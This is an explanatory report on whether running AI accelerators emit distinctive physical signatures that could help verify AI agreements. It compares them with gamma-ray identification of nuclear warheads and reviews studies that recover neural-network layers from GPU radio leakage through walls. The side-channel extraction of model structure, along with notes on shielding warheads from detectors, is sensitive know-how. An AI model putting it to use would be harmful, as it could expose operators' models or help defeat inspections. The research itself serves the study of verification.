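# Whether Running AI Accelerators Emit a Device-Specific Physical Signature

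## What a running accelerator gives off, and what would count as a signature

An AI accelerator is a chip used mainly for the matrix arithmetic in AI models. Examples are NVIDIA's H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Like any electrical machine, a running accelerator draws power and gives off heat. It also leaks weak magnetic and radio fields, and its cooling equipment makes noise. Instruments can detect these emissions, some from a few millimetres away and others from orbit.

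Accelerator emissions have drawn attention because several proposed international agreements on AI would need inspectors to find hidden chips, or to check what declared chips are doing, without relying on the operator's account. Emissions are attractive because an operator can falsify a software log more easily than a magnetic field, but they only help if they are distinctive. A gamma-ray spectrum identifies a particular radioactive isotope, while it is much less obvious that any emission from an accelerator distinguishes it from another computer or from a factory.

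### Where the electricity goes

Matrix multiplication breaks into many small products that can run at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines AI chips by their efficiency at such parallel work, in contrast to ordinary processors (CPUs). NVIDIA's GPUs contain special circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one case in which a single instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 block of numbers by a 16-by-8 block. The same chips can also run work unrelated to AI.

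In a modern server, power often arrives at 48 volts, while the chip's transistors need between 0.6 and 0.8 volts. Voltage regulators next to the chip make the last step down. Power is voltage times current, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A 1,200-watt chip running at 0.7 volts needs nearly 1,700 amperes, according to *The Anatomy of AI Power*, or roughly a hundred times what an ordinary household circuit can carry. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews designs that put the regulators directly beneath the chip. This shortens the current's path and should also shrink the loop that produces a magnetic field.

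Each conversion loses some electricity as heat. Texas Instruments' *Power delivery trade-offs when preparing for the next wave of AI computing* (2025) gives peak efficiencies of 98%, 98% and 92% for three successive stages between an 800-volt supply and the chip, or about 88% overall, so about 12% of the electricity turns to heat before it reaches the chip. The rest is used to switch transistors and to read, write and refresh memory. It also becomes heat, which fans or circulating liquid carry away, except for a negligible share that escapes as radio waves or sound. Heat is therefore a good measure of how much power a machine uses, but an observer can learn little else from it, because 700 watts from an H100 GPU warm the air as much as 700 watts from a heater.

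The more informative by-products are small:

- The supply current rises and falls as the chip does more or less work.
- That current surrounds the power cables with a magnetic field, which rises and falls with it.
- Clocks, memory and voltage regulators leak radio waves.
- Fans and pumps make sound.

At peak operation, GPUs draw only about 41% of a facility's power, based on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, that all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and that the facility draws 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment. Together, these ratios mean the facility draws about 2.44 times the power of its GPUs.

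Analysts usually state the size of a site in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The chip alone draws 700 watts, similar to an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The figure is higher when it includes the chip's share of the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kW each, so a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and has to get rid of about as much heat.

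One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is only a rule of thumb, and newer chips are making it less accurate. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of power for computing equipment, or 0.85 kW each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures for a site that work out to 1.2 kW each now and a projected 0.44 kW in 2028. An observer can therefore convert a power reading into an amount of computing only if they already know roughly which chips are inside.

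### Four things an emission might identify

*MASINT* (2022), a primer from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), covers measurement and signature intelligence, the branch of intelligence work concerned with this kind of evidence. It defines a signature as "a unique set of characteristics that differentiate one item or event from another". Its example is a pair of bicycles, a beach cruiser that hums on wide tyres and a street bike that clicks through its gears. Both make noise, and a listener can tell which one went past because the noises differ.

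An emission from an accelerator could support four different identifications, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

- Site type means what a facility is: an AI data centre, some other data centre, a cryptocurrency mine, a factory. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite images by a combination of external cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
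- Hardware type means what kind of chip is running: an AI accelerator, an ordinary processor, a mining chip. Horvath and colleagues tuned a radio receiver to 2,565 MHz, the standard boosted clock frequency of the RTX 4090 graphics card they were studying. If only one model of chip leaked at a given frequency, a signal there would reveal the model.
- Workload class means what the chip is doing: training, inference, or work unrelated to AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, told these three apart with 97% accuracy from the supply current of an H200.
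- An individual unit is one particular chip, as distinct from others of the same model. An inspector who could recognise individual units could check that the H200 in a given slot is the one that was there last year, and not a substitute.

Gargiulo and Kulp took all their recordings from one device, which they knew in advance was an H200. Their result is about workload class. It does not show whether someone who didn't know what the device was could have used the same current to identify it as an H200, or even as an accelerator.

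Detection is weaker than any of the four, since it establishes only that something is there and switched on. In the 1950s John Johnson, a US Army scientist, measured how much more detail people looking through night-vision equipment needed to identify an object than to detect it. To notice an object half the time, they needed an image with about one pair of lines of resolution across the object. They needed about four pairs to tell a person from a car, and more than six to tell which car it was.

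A data centre is usually hard to identify because other sources have similar emissions, rather than because its signal is faint. Its electricity use is high and flat, with little difference between day and night. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the same is true of cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, businesses with a lot of refrigeration, and factories that run a continuous process. Smaller installations are even harder to distinguish. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container and draw about 100 kW, which is an unremarkable load among millions of mid-size commercial customers. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would send inspectors to about 10,000 innocent customers for every million it checked.

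### Training, inference and the shape of the load

Workload class has the clearest physical basis of the four. Training uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, but in different patterns over time.

Training repeats the same step. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a parameter matrix W to produce an output y = Wx. At the end of the pass, the software computes the error between the model's output and the desired one.

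The backward pass then goes back through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to that error. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, as in the forward pass, because the software needs a gradient (the direction and size of a correction) for the parameters W and another for the input x. It passes the second gradient to the previous layer. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The forward pass appeared as a short interval of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one.

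In a large run, many chips work on different portions of the data, so they have to exchange and combine their gradients before any of them can continue. During the exchange, much of the arithmetic hardware is idle and power falls. The optimizer then uses the combined gradients to update the parameters, which involves a lot of memory traffic but little arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update left a brief, deep dip in power, which did more than anything else to make training recognisable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models large synchronised runs in which the whole cycle repeats about once a second, a rhythm known as the training cadence.

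In practice, engineers often overlap the exchange with computation to save time. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) reports that overlap raises peak power, so the exchange can add to the load instead of interrupting it. Some runs do several forward and backward passes before each update. Most also pause occasionally to save a copy of the model, and Wang and colleagues saw power drop to a plateau each time. Even in these lulls, the GPU is not fully idle. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), which includes current measurements from training a small language model, distinguishes the low points of a training loop, when the chip keeps its clocks high for the next batch, from true idleness, when it may draw far less.

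Inference has a forward pass but no backward pass or optimizer update. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a short, high-power phase called prefill. It then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in a longer phase called decode. During decode the chip is kept waiting for data from memory, which is why language models generally draw well below a GPU's rated power in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025).

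Whether inference produces a regular pattern depends on how the operator serves the model. Kimpson and colleagues assume it has no stable pattern, because modern serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step. That is reasonable for a busy public service, though they modeled the inference load mathematically rather than measuring it. Wang and colleagues did measure a repeating pattern on a server that always had a fixed number of requests in progress. The pattern arose because the requests started together, finished at about the same time, and were replaced by a new group. Image generators can be even more regular. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* describes one whose power hit the GPU's limit 25 times per batch, once for each round of removing noise from the image. A regular pattern is therefore good evidence of a repetitive program, but more detail is needed to show that the program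 is training.

### How far the fields reach

A changing current produces changing electric and magnetic fields. In the region close to the source, called the near field, much of the energy in those fields flows out and back with each cycle. Farther away, in the far field, the remaining fields form a radio wave that carries its energy away. For a source much smaller than the wavelength, the transition occurs at a distance of about the wavelength divided by 2π. The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency, so low-frequency signals have very large near fields.

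Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of what characterises AI work in the supply current lies below about 20 kHz. A 20 kHz ripple has a wavelength of 15 km, and its near field extends about 2.4 km, so a sensor across the street would be well inside it. This makes detection harder, because the magnetic field of a small current loop falls as one over the cube of the distance in the near field. Moving a sensor from 1 cm to 1 m weakens the field a millionfold, and moving it on to 10 m weakens it another thousandfold. Little of the signal escapes as a wave either, because a circuit a few centimetres across is a very poor antenna for a wavelength of 15 km.

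The sensor therefore has to be placed on the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that closes around a conductor and responds to the changing magnetic field of the current inside. They put it around the positive wires only, because the return current flows the other way and would have cancelled the field if the coil had enclosed it too. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues had already used magnetic sensing to spy on the structure of models running on GPUs.

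A chip's activity can also be measured from farther away, through the power wiring. When a GPU draws more current, so do the server's power supply, the rack and eventually the building, and the change does not fade with the cube of the distance. But power supplies and energy storage along the way smooth out fast fluctuations, and other equipment on the same circuit dilutes the rest. Kimpson and colleagues expect practical meters at the rack or the building to take about ten readings a second, compared with ten million for the probe on the H200. That is enough to follow a cycle that repeats every second, but not a 20 kHz ripple.

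At the other end of the spectrum, a leak at 5 GHz has a wavelength of 6 cm, and the field that clings to a small source gives way to a travelling wave after about 1 cm. A graphics card is several wavelengths long at this frequency and can radiate quite well. For a source of this size engineers use a different boundary for the far field:

R = 2D²/λ

Here D is the largest dimension of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength. For a 30 cm card at 5 GHz, R is 2 × 0.3² / 0.06, or 3 m. The card also radiates within that distance, but waves from its different parts arrive out of step, and the signal strength varies unevenly from place to place. Beyond 3 m, the field is inversely proportional to distance, so doubling the distance halves it, whereas the near field of a small loop would drop to an eighth.

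The formula gives the right boundary only if D is the size of the part that radiates. Horvath and colleagues used the RTX 4090's silicon die, which is 2.5 cm across, and a wavelength of about 12 cm, and got a boundary of about 1 cm. That would put their antennas, at 25 cm and 100 cm, well into the far field. But they add that the die may not be the source. If a whole 30 cm card radiates, the boundary moves out to 1.5 m and both antennas are inside it. They still received a signal, but in that case its strength at 1 m would be a poor basis for predicting its strength at 10 m.

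High-frequency leaks can also carry slow patterns. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe how memory clocks, memory refresh circuits and voltage regulators emit radio signals continuously, and how the GPU's activity, above all its memory traffic, varies the strength of those signals. AM radio carries a voice in the same way, by varying the strength of a high-frequency wave. An observer can therefore measure slow power patterns along the wires and high-frequency leaks through the air, but a slow pattern reaches a distant antenna only on a high-frequency carrier.

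## The standard of comparison: how radiation identifies nuclear material

Proposals for verifying AI agreements often borrow from nuclear arms control, with chips in place of uranium and plutonium. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an online essay about how rival states could inspect each other's data centres, bases the analogy on "tracking a single scarce resource (fissile material, compute chips)". Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and a bomb needs several kilograms of it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also favour controls on chips because, as physical objects, chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

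Two arguments that AI computing can be detected do not require chips to emit anything distinctive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives "Compute is detectable" as a reason to base verification on computing power. Here, "detectable" means that large-scale AI needs big clusters of hardware and a lot of resources, which are hard to miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding secret data centres by their visual and heat signatures.

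On the other side, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes close to saying that chips have nothing like radiation. He thinks inspectors could keep accounts of chips much as they do of uranium. But the centrifuges that produce weapons-grade uranium also scatter unique particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and he sees "no obvious analogues for AI". His point concerns these particles, not the gamma rays from the material itself.

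Other critics of the analogy have different objections. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn write that AI has "no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium", but they are discussing whether governments can restrict access to an input. They accept that chips are the closest counterpart. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries.

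In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. She notes that many of the agency's tools depend on measuring nuclear material. She develops three AI equivalents in detail, none of which depends on detecting an emission: a database of public information, voluntary reporting and an inventory of hardware.

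So the two sides disagree less about physics than their slogans suggest. Whether accelerators have anything comparable to radiation depends partly on how well radiation identifies nuclear material, and it has serious limitations.

### Why a gamma-ray spectrum identifies an isotope

Isotopes are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons, but uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. A nucleus can hold only certain amounts of internal energy, called its energy levels, which depend on how many protons and neutrons it has.

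When a uranium-235 nucleus decays, it throws out two protons and two neutrons bound together as an alpha particle. The nucleus left behind often has more than its minimum energy. It drops to a lower level and gives off the difference as a gamma ray, a high-energy photon:

E(gamma ray) = E(upper level) − E(lower level)

The levels are the same in every nucleus of a given isotope, so the gamma rays always come out at the same energies. For uranium-235, the strongest are at about 186,000 electron volts. The random motion of particles at room temperature involves about 0.025 electron volts, some seven million times less, and chemical bonds involve only a few electron volts. Heating the uranium or turning it into a different compound therefore has practically no effect on the gamma-ray energies. The shape of the object affects how many gamma rays escape, but those that escape without hitting anything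 keep their original energy. The decay continues even when the material is not in use.

A germanium detector turns each gamma ray it absorbs into an electrical pulse proportional to the energy. Sorting the pulses by size produces a spectrum, in which each characteristic energy appears as a narrow peak, or line. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, give these values for some of the main lines, along with the rates they recorded from a real warhead:

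| Isotope | Line (keV) | Gamma rays per gram per second | Recorded from the warhead, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 185.74 | 42,000 | 1.87 |
| Uranium-235 | 205.33 | 3,800 | 0.36 |
| Uranium-238 | 1,001.00 | 81 | 0.08 |
| Plutonium-239 | 375.02 | 36,300 | 0.86 |
| Plutonium-239 | 413.69 | 34,600 | 1.58 |
| Plutonium-239 | 769.37 | 252 | 0.16 |

The uranium-238 line comes from protactinium-234m, one of uranium-238's decay products. Plutonium-239 emits about 140 times as many gamma rays at 414 keV as at 769 keV, but the detector recorded only ten times as many because higher-energy gamma rays pass through metal more easily.

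An isotope with several lines is very hard to mistake for something else, because a look-alike would have to match all of the energies in plausible proportions. Fetter and colleagues found plutonium-239 lines at 14 different energies. But a detector needs fine enough energy resolution to separate the lines. Their germanium detector could distinguish energies about 2 keV apart. Sodium iodide, another common detector material, has a resolution of about 10%, or roughly 40 keV at 400 keV, which would blur plutonium's lines at 375 and 414 keV into one.

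### The Black Sea experiment

In the late 1980s, sea-launched cruise missiles were holding up arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. They are small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The Soviet government thought inspectors could verify a limit on the nuclear ones, but the US government disagreed. *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) describes how the Soviet side tried to break the impasse by inviting American physicists aboard the cruiser Slava. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the visit, which took place off Yalta on 5 July 1989. Neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma-ray detector so close to one of its warheads.

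The hosts said the ship carried a single nuclear warhead and told the visitors which launch tube it was in. American and Soviet teams then tried seven types of detector. Six measured gamma rays, and the seventh, carried by a helicopter, counted neutrons.

The American team placed a germanium crystal, about 6 cm long and 6 cm across, on top of the tube, 73 cm from the centre of the missile. They recorded 393 gamma rays per second over three measurements totalling 24 minutes. They recorded 36 per second on the empty tube next to that one, and 11 per second on the deck about 30 m away, almost all of which was natural background.

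The spectrum from the loaded tube had 32 significant peaks, and Fetter and colleagues found a likely source for all but one. For example, they attributed a peak at 422.6 keV to plutonium-239, which has a line at 422.57 keV. Some peaks did not come from the warhead, including one from natural potassium and one from fallout from past nuclear explosions or accidents. Ordinary materials could not explain the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 lines, because they contain only minute amounts of either isotope.

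The team also found a line at 2,614 keV that pointed to uranium-232, which forms in reactors and does not occur naturally. The Soviet Union must therefore have made the warhead's uranium partly from reprocessed reactor fuel. The weak uranium-238 line implied that this isotope made up only 4% to 6% of the uranium, so the uranium was highly enriched.

The spectrum revealed much less about the warhead's design. Fetter and colleagues could fit the plutonium data with models containing 3 to 6 kg of plutonium and 3 to 10 cm of explosive, because a change in one part of the model could make up for a change in another. Of the four kinds of identification, the result is closest to identifying hardware type. There was only one warhead on board, so the experiment could not test whether a spectrum can also distinguish warheads of the same design.

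### Identification at four metres, detection at seventy-six

Fetter and colleagues estimated that, with ten minutes of counting, the germanium detector could have identified uranium-235 or plutonium-239 from up to about 4 m above the warhead. To the side, where the tube blocked more radiation, the limits were 1.5 m for uranium and 3 m for plutonium. In front, through the lid, they were 6 m and 12 m.

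Counting gamma rays of every energy is not a reliable way to find a warhead at a distance, even though it collects far more counts than the strongest uranium-235 and plutonium-239 lines, which together supplied less than 1% of the counts on the tube. With a perfectly even background, the total count would have revealed the warhead at 13 to 20 m. But the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 m of the ship, which cut the range to between 2 and 5 m. A bigger detector or a longer count would not have helped, because this variation would not average out like random noise. A high total could also have come from another radioactive object, such as depleted-uranium ammunition. A Soviet group tried a sodium iodide array of a quarter of a square metre on a ship passing alongside, and failed to detect the warhead.

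Neutrons could be detected from farther away. Plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium, sometimes splits spontaneously and emits neutrons. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes how two Soviet helicopters flew past the cruiser with neutron detectors, one at about 30 m and the other at nearly 80 m. The team divided the ship into ten zones along its length and set a threshold for each at three standard deviations above the expected background.

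At 30 m, the zone containing the warhead gave 6.9 counts per second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At the greater distance, which the data table gives as 76 m, the same zone gave 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7. The second result is much less convincing. If the signal falls with the square of the distance, 6.9 counts per second at 30 m should drop to only about 1.1 at 76 m, so chance or an uneven background probably helped raise the reading above the threshold. Fetter and von Hippel also give the signal at that distance as about one neutron per second.

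Even a strong neutron signal is less specific than a gamma-ray spectrum. The helicopter's detector counted neutrons without sorting them by energy, so it could show that a neutron source was on board and roughly where, but not which isotope produced them. A ship's reactor also emits neutrons, so Belyaev and colleagues could distinguish a warhead from a reactor only if the two were far enough apart along the ship. They thought that identifying the type of weapon would need closer inspection.

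### Calculated ranges

The Slava's warhead was only one design, but Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, calculated the radiation from four simplified designs. Each had a core of either 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 4 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, surrounded by a tamper of either tungsten or depleted uranium (mostly uranium-238). A tamper is a heavy layer that holds the core together for a moment as it explodes.

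Radiation spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. If the average background is steady and well known, a detector can pick up a signal weaker than the background by counting for long enough. Over a time t, the number of counts from the source grows in proportion to t, while random fluctuations in the background grow only as the square root of t. Setting the signal equal to five standard deviations of those fluctuations gives the maximum range:

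r = (Aε / 400π²b)^¼ × S^½ × t^¼

Here S is the number of particles the source emits per second, A is the detector's area, ε is the share of arriving particles that it records, and b is the background. Because of the fourth root, doubling the range takes 16 times the counting time or 16 times the detector area. For one minute of counting, with detectors of about 10 kg and 100 kg, the results were:

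| Core | Tamper | Neutron range | Gamma-ray range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Tungsten | 0.1–0.3 m | 0.1–0.2 m |
| Uranium | Depleted uranium | 0.9–2 m | 8–15 m |
| Plutonium | Tungsten | 15–40 m | 0.4–2 m |
| Plutonium | Depleted uranium | 15–40 m | 6–10 m |

Measuring for a full hour extends the neutron detection range for plutonium to between 40 and 110 m. These are theoretical maxima for these designs, since a real background may be neither steady nor well known. The five-standard-deviation threshold limits false alarms from random fluctuations to fewer than three in ten million measurements, but it does not prevent false alarms from other sources that emit similar radiation.

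The uranium core with a tungsten tamper is "virtually undetectable", although it contains three times as much fissile material as the plutonium designs. Uranium-235 emits very few neutrons. It emits many gamma rays, but mostly at low energies, and uranium is so dense that a 186 keV gamma ray travels only about a third of a millimetre through it on average. Most of these gamma rays from inside the core never reach its surface, and the tungsten stops nearly all the rest.

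Fetter and his co-authors chose this design as a worst case and doubted that either country had such a warhead in its arsenal. If the tamper were beryllium instead, which absorbs far less, a detector could pick up the 186 keV line from 6 m in a minute. Less than one part per billion of uranium-232 in the core would make the warhead detectable from tens of metres. The detection range therefore depends heavily on impurities and surrounding materials. The same is true of plutonium, where the impurity plutonium-240 produces about 98% of the neutrons.

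### Shielding

A country could also hide a warhead on purpose. To hide one of the plutonium designs from a hand-held neutron detector measuring for one minute from 1 m away, it would need a 20 cm blanket of lithium hydride weighing at least 300 kg. Hiding the gamma rays emitted by a depleted-uranium tamper would take another 600 to 1,200 kg of tungsten. This shielding is too heavy for most weapons ready for use, but a warhead could sit in a shielded box or room during an inspection.

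Purer plutonium would also reduce the neutron signal. It would have to contain 400 to 4,000 times less plutonium-240 than usual, which *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* estimates would cost between one and several million dollars per warhead.

Inspectors can detect shielding if they can get close enough. The launch tube on the Slava had enough space for a tungsten layer to hide the warhead, but Fetter and colleagues point out that inspectors could have found the layer by eye or by shining gamma rays through the tube. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* lists density, along with gamma rays and neutrons, among the signatures of weapons material. Inspectors can also fire neutrons at an object to split some of its nuclei and then look for the particles that come out. This works even on the uranium and tungsten design, from up to about 16 m away with an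 hour of measurement, but it requires a powerful neutron source and creates a radiation hazard.

### What an accelerator's emissions would have to match

The short range of radiation makes it a poor way to search a country. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had special powers after the Gulf War. At known sites, the IAEA combines measurements with other safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites its 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras, compared with 400 radiation and other sensors.

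A chip emission detectable only from a few centimetres or metres away is therefore not necessarily worse than radiation, and could still help an inspector who is already in the building. Specificity is the harder standard to meet. Uranium-235 emits the same gamma-ray lines in a warhead, a fuel rod or a laboratory sample, and no other material shares the full pattern. An accelerator's emissions would need a feature that stays the same across servers, programs and cooling systems, and that other electronics lack.

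A warhead in storage emits much the same radiation as one ready to fire, but an accelerator without power has no supply current to measure and no running clock to leak radio waves. Better detectors cannot remove this disadvantage. The draft agreement on superintelligence would have some chips switched off, with inspectors or other approved methods continually checking that they stay off. A sensor next to a known chip could help by showing when someone turned it on, but emissions could not reveal a warehouse of unplugged chips.

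## Radio leakage from graphics cards, measured through walls

Radio waves from a running graphics card can be detected from about as far away as the gamma rays that identify a warhead. Xiao and colleagues could follow a neural network's work on a GPU from up to 6 m away, and a concrete wall made little difference. Three other studies, two of them from 2022, detected similar leakage from 1 m or more. All four studies measured individual graphics cards in ordinary rooms. None took measurements at a data centre, so the range for a whole site has to be calculated.

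### Where the signal comes from

On a graphics card, wiring on the circuit board connects the processor to the memory chips around it. This wiring carries a clock signal that switches billions of times a second to coordinate data transfers, and it also acts as a small antenna. In *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues looked for this leakage from six NVIDIA and AMD cards. They found hardly any emission from the processor's clock but clear emission from the memory clock. On an AMD Radeon RX 580, a signal appeared just below 2,000 MHz when the memory clock ran at that speed, and disappeared when the clock moved to 600 or 4,000 MHz.

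Graphics cards change clock speed constantly to save power, so Zhan and colleagues could roughly track how busy a card was by watching one frequency. They got a more detailed record by locking NVIDIA cards at their top speed. A second signal then appeared at one eighth of the memory's data rate, and its strength rose and fell with memory traffic. They suspected that it came from another clock in the memory system but did not find that clock.

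Neural networks produced this second signal without any locking, because they keep the card at a high speed anyway. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues recorded it at 1,700 MHz from an RTX 2080 2 m away, first in the open and then behind 16 cm of drywall. In both cases they could pick out the network's larger layers by eye, but the shortest layers were hard to see or tell apart. They described the work as preliminary.

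Xiao and colleagues express the mechanism as a product of two signals:

s(t) = c(t) × m(t)

Here c(t) is the carrier and m(t) is memory activity. When the network starts a layer that moves a lot of data, m(t) jumps and the radio signal gets stronger. Layers differ in how much data they move and for how long, so the signal's strength rises and falls in steps as the network runs.

Manufacturers deliberately shift the clock's frequency back and forth about 30,000 times a second, which spreads the carrier's energy over several megahertz rather than concentrating it in a narrow spectral line. Sudden changes in memory traffic spread it further. In Xiao and colleagues' model, each change adds some signal at every frequency f, with a strength proportional to 1/|f − f₀|, where f₀ is a frequency of the carrier. All five of their cards had memory clocks above 6 GHz, beyond the range of their receiver,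 yet they found the same pattern anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. They chose 5 GHz to avoid Wi-Fi channels, which begin at 5.15 GHz.

In the model, each jump is instantaneous. Real circuits take time to change, so the clock alone may not explain a signal a gigahertz or more below the clock frequency. Some of the signal may have come from voltage regulators or memory refresh circuits, but Xiao and colleagues did not isolate the source.

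### Five graphics cards, at up to seven metres

The five cards were consumer models from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, each in a desktop computer. The receiver and antenna fitted in a backpack and normally stood 1 m away. Xiao and colleagues ran 2,820 different neural networks of 2 to 152 layers in a total of 141,000 inference trials.

Only 26,000 of those trials were radio recordings. In the other 115,000, software on the computer logged the memory traffic directly, which is much easier to automate. Xiao and colleagues first trained the program that would interpret the radio signal on these logs, then trained it further on half of the radio recordings and tested it on the other half. The training on logs raised its accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%. This is also good evidence for the mechanism, since the logs could hardly have helped if memory traffic had little to do with the leakage.

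At 97.6% of the moments in a recording, the program correctly named the type of layer that was running. None of the test networks had appeared in its training data. The program also estimated settings such as the size of a layer's filters with 94.0% accuracy.

To see how conditions affected the results, Xiao and colleagues used one card, an RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 unfamiliar networks for each test. They placed the receiver in the next room, behind three kinds of wall:

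| Between the card and the receiver | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |

Engineers measure this kind of loss in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 and 40 dB a factor of 10,000. Zhan and colleagues found that a 15 cm plaster wall weakened their signals by at most 1.3 dB and a concrete wall of similar thickness by between 4 and 9 dB. Higher-frequency signals usually lose more power in concrete, so the loss at 5 GHz may have been greater. Even so, moving a receiver from 1 m to 5 m away in the open weakens the signal by 14 dB, more than any of these walls did.

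Distance had a larger effect. Layer accuracy was still above 86.7% at 5 m but fell to 42.3% at 7 m, and Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 m. Going from 5 m to 7 m only halves the signal's power, so accuracy probably fell this sharply because the signal was already close to the noise. A receiver at 7 m might still have been able to tell that the card was running, but the experiment did not test how far away that would work.

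Interference could shorten the range. A Wi-Fi access point transmitting at 5.18 GHz, 1 m from the computer, lowered layer accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%. With the access point 2 m away, accuracy was 96.6%.

A better antenna should extend the range. Xiao and colleagues also tried a parabolic dish, which worked from more than 10 m away, though they call the test preliminary and give no accuracy for it. Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, received a GPU's leakage at 14 m with a directional antenna, but software on the computer was switching the GPU's activity in a deliberate pattern, which produces a signal that is easier to receive than leakage from ordinary work.

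All the recordings in the main experiment were of neural networks running inference, and the program's task was to identify each network's layers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that radio leakage carries detailed information about a known workload, but it did not test whether the leakage reveals the workload class, meaning whether a card is training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated to AI.

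### A language model at one metre

Horvath and colleagues recorded their RTX 4090 while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They put a sheet of glass between the card and the antenna for the recordings at 1 m, but not for those at 25 cm.

Each forward pass, which generates one token, showed up as a separate burst in the signal. Recordings of runs that produced one to five tokens contained a matching number of bursts. Horvath and colleagues do not give the distance for these recordings. The first burst was always longer than the rest. They attribute this partly to caching, but prefill would have the same effect. The bursts also got longer when the card processed more requests at once.

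These patterns could help identify the class of workload, because language-model inference should produce a series of bursts, one long and the rest shorter. The pattern would be a more useful marker if someone had also recorded other programs on the same card and found that they did not produce it.

Finer details, such as individual parameters, were much harder to recover. Horvath and colleagues found traces of individual parameters in the signal even at 1 m through glass, but this took two million recordings, and the results were still worse than with one million at 25 cm without glass. The test also assumed that the listener already knew the neighbouring parameters. Horvath and colleagues consider this kind of leakage not yet practical to exploit, and expect metal shielding to stop it at a distance.

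Horvath and colleagues had made the task harder by measuring leakage from the processor's clock, which they thought would carry more information about the arithmetic, although the memory's signal was much stronger. When the batch of requests was large enough, monitoring software reported that the clock had risen from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz, but the leakage stayed at 2,565 MHz and was negligible at the new frequency. The frequency of a leak is therefore not always a reliable guide to the chip's speed. The researchers suggest that the clock was jumping between the two frequencies.

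### Web pages leak too

Zhan and colleagues studied web browsing rather than AI. They tested whether a neighbour could tell which websites someone was visiting, since browsers use the graphics card to draw pages. With a GTX 1650 at 6 m, their program picked the right website out of 50 93.2% of the time, against 2% for random guessing. The computer had a translucent side panel, as many gaming machines do. An all-metal case weakened the signal in some directions, but in many others they could still detect every card's signal from 3 m or more.

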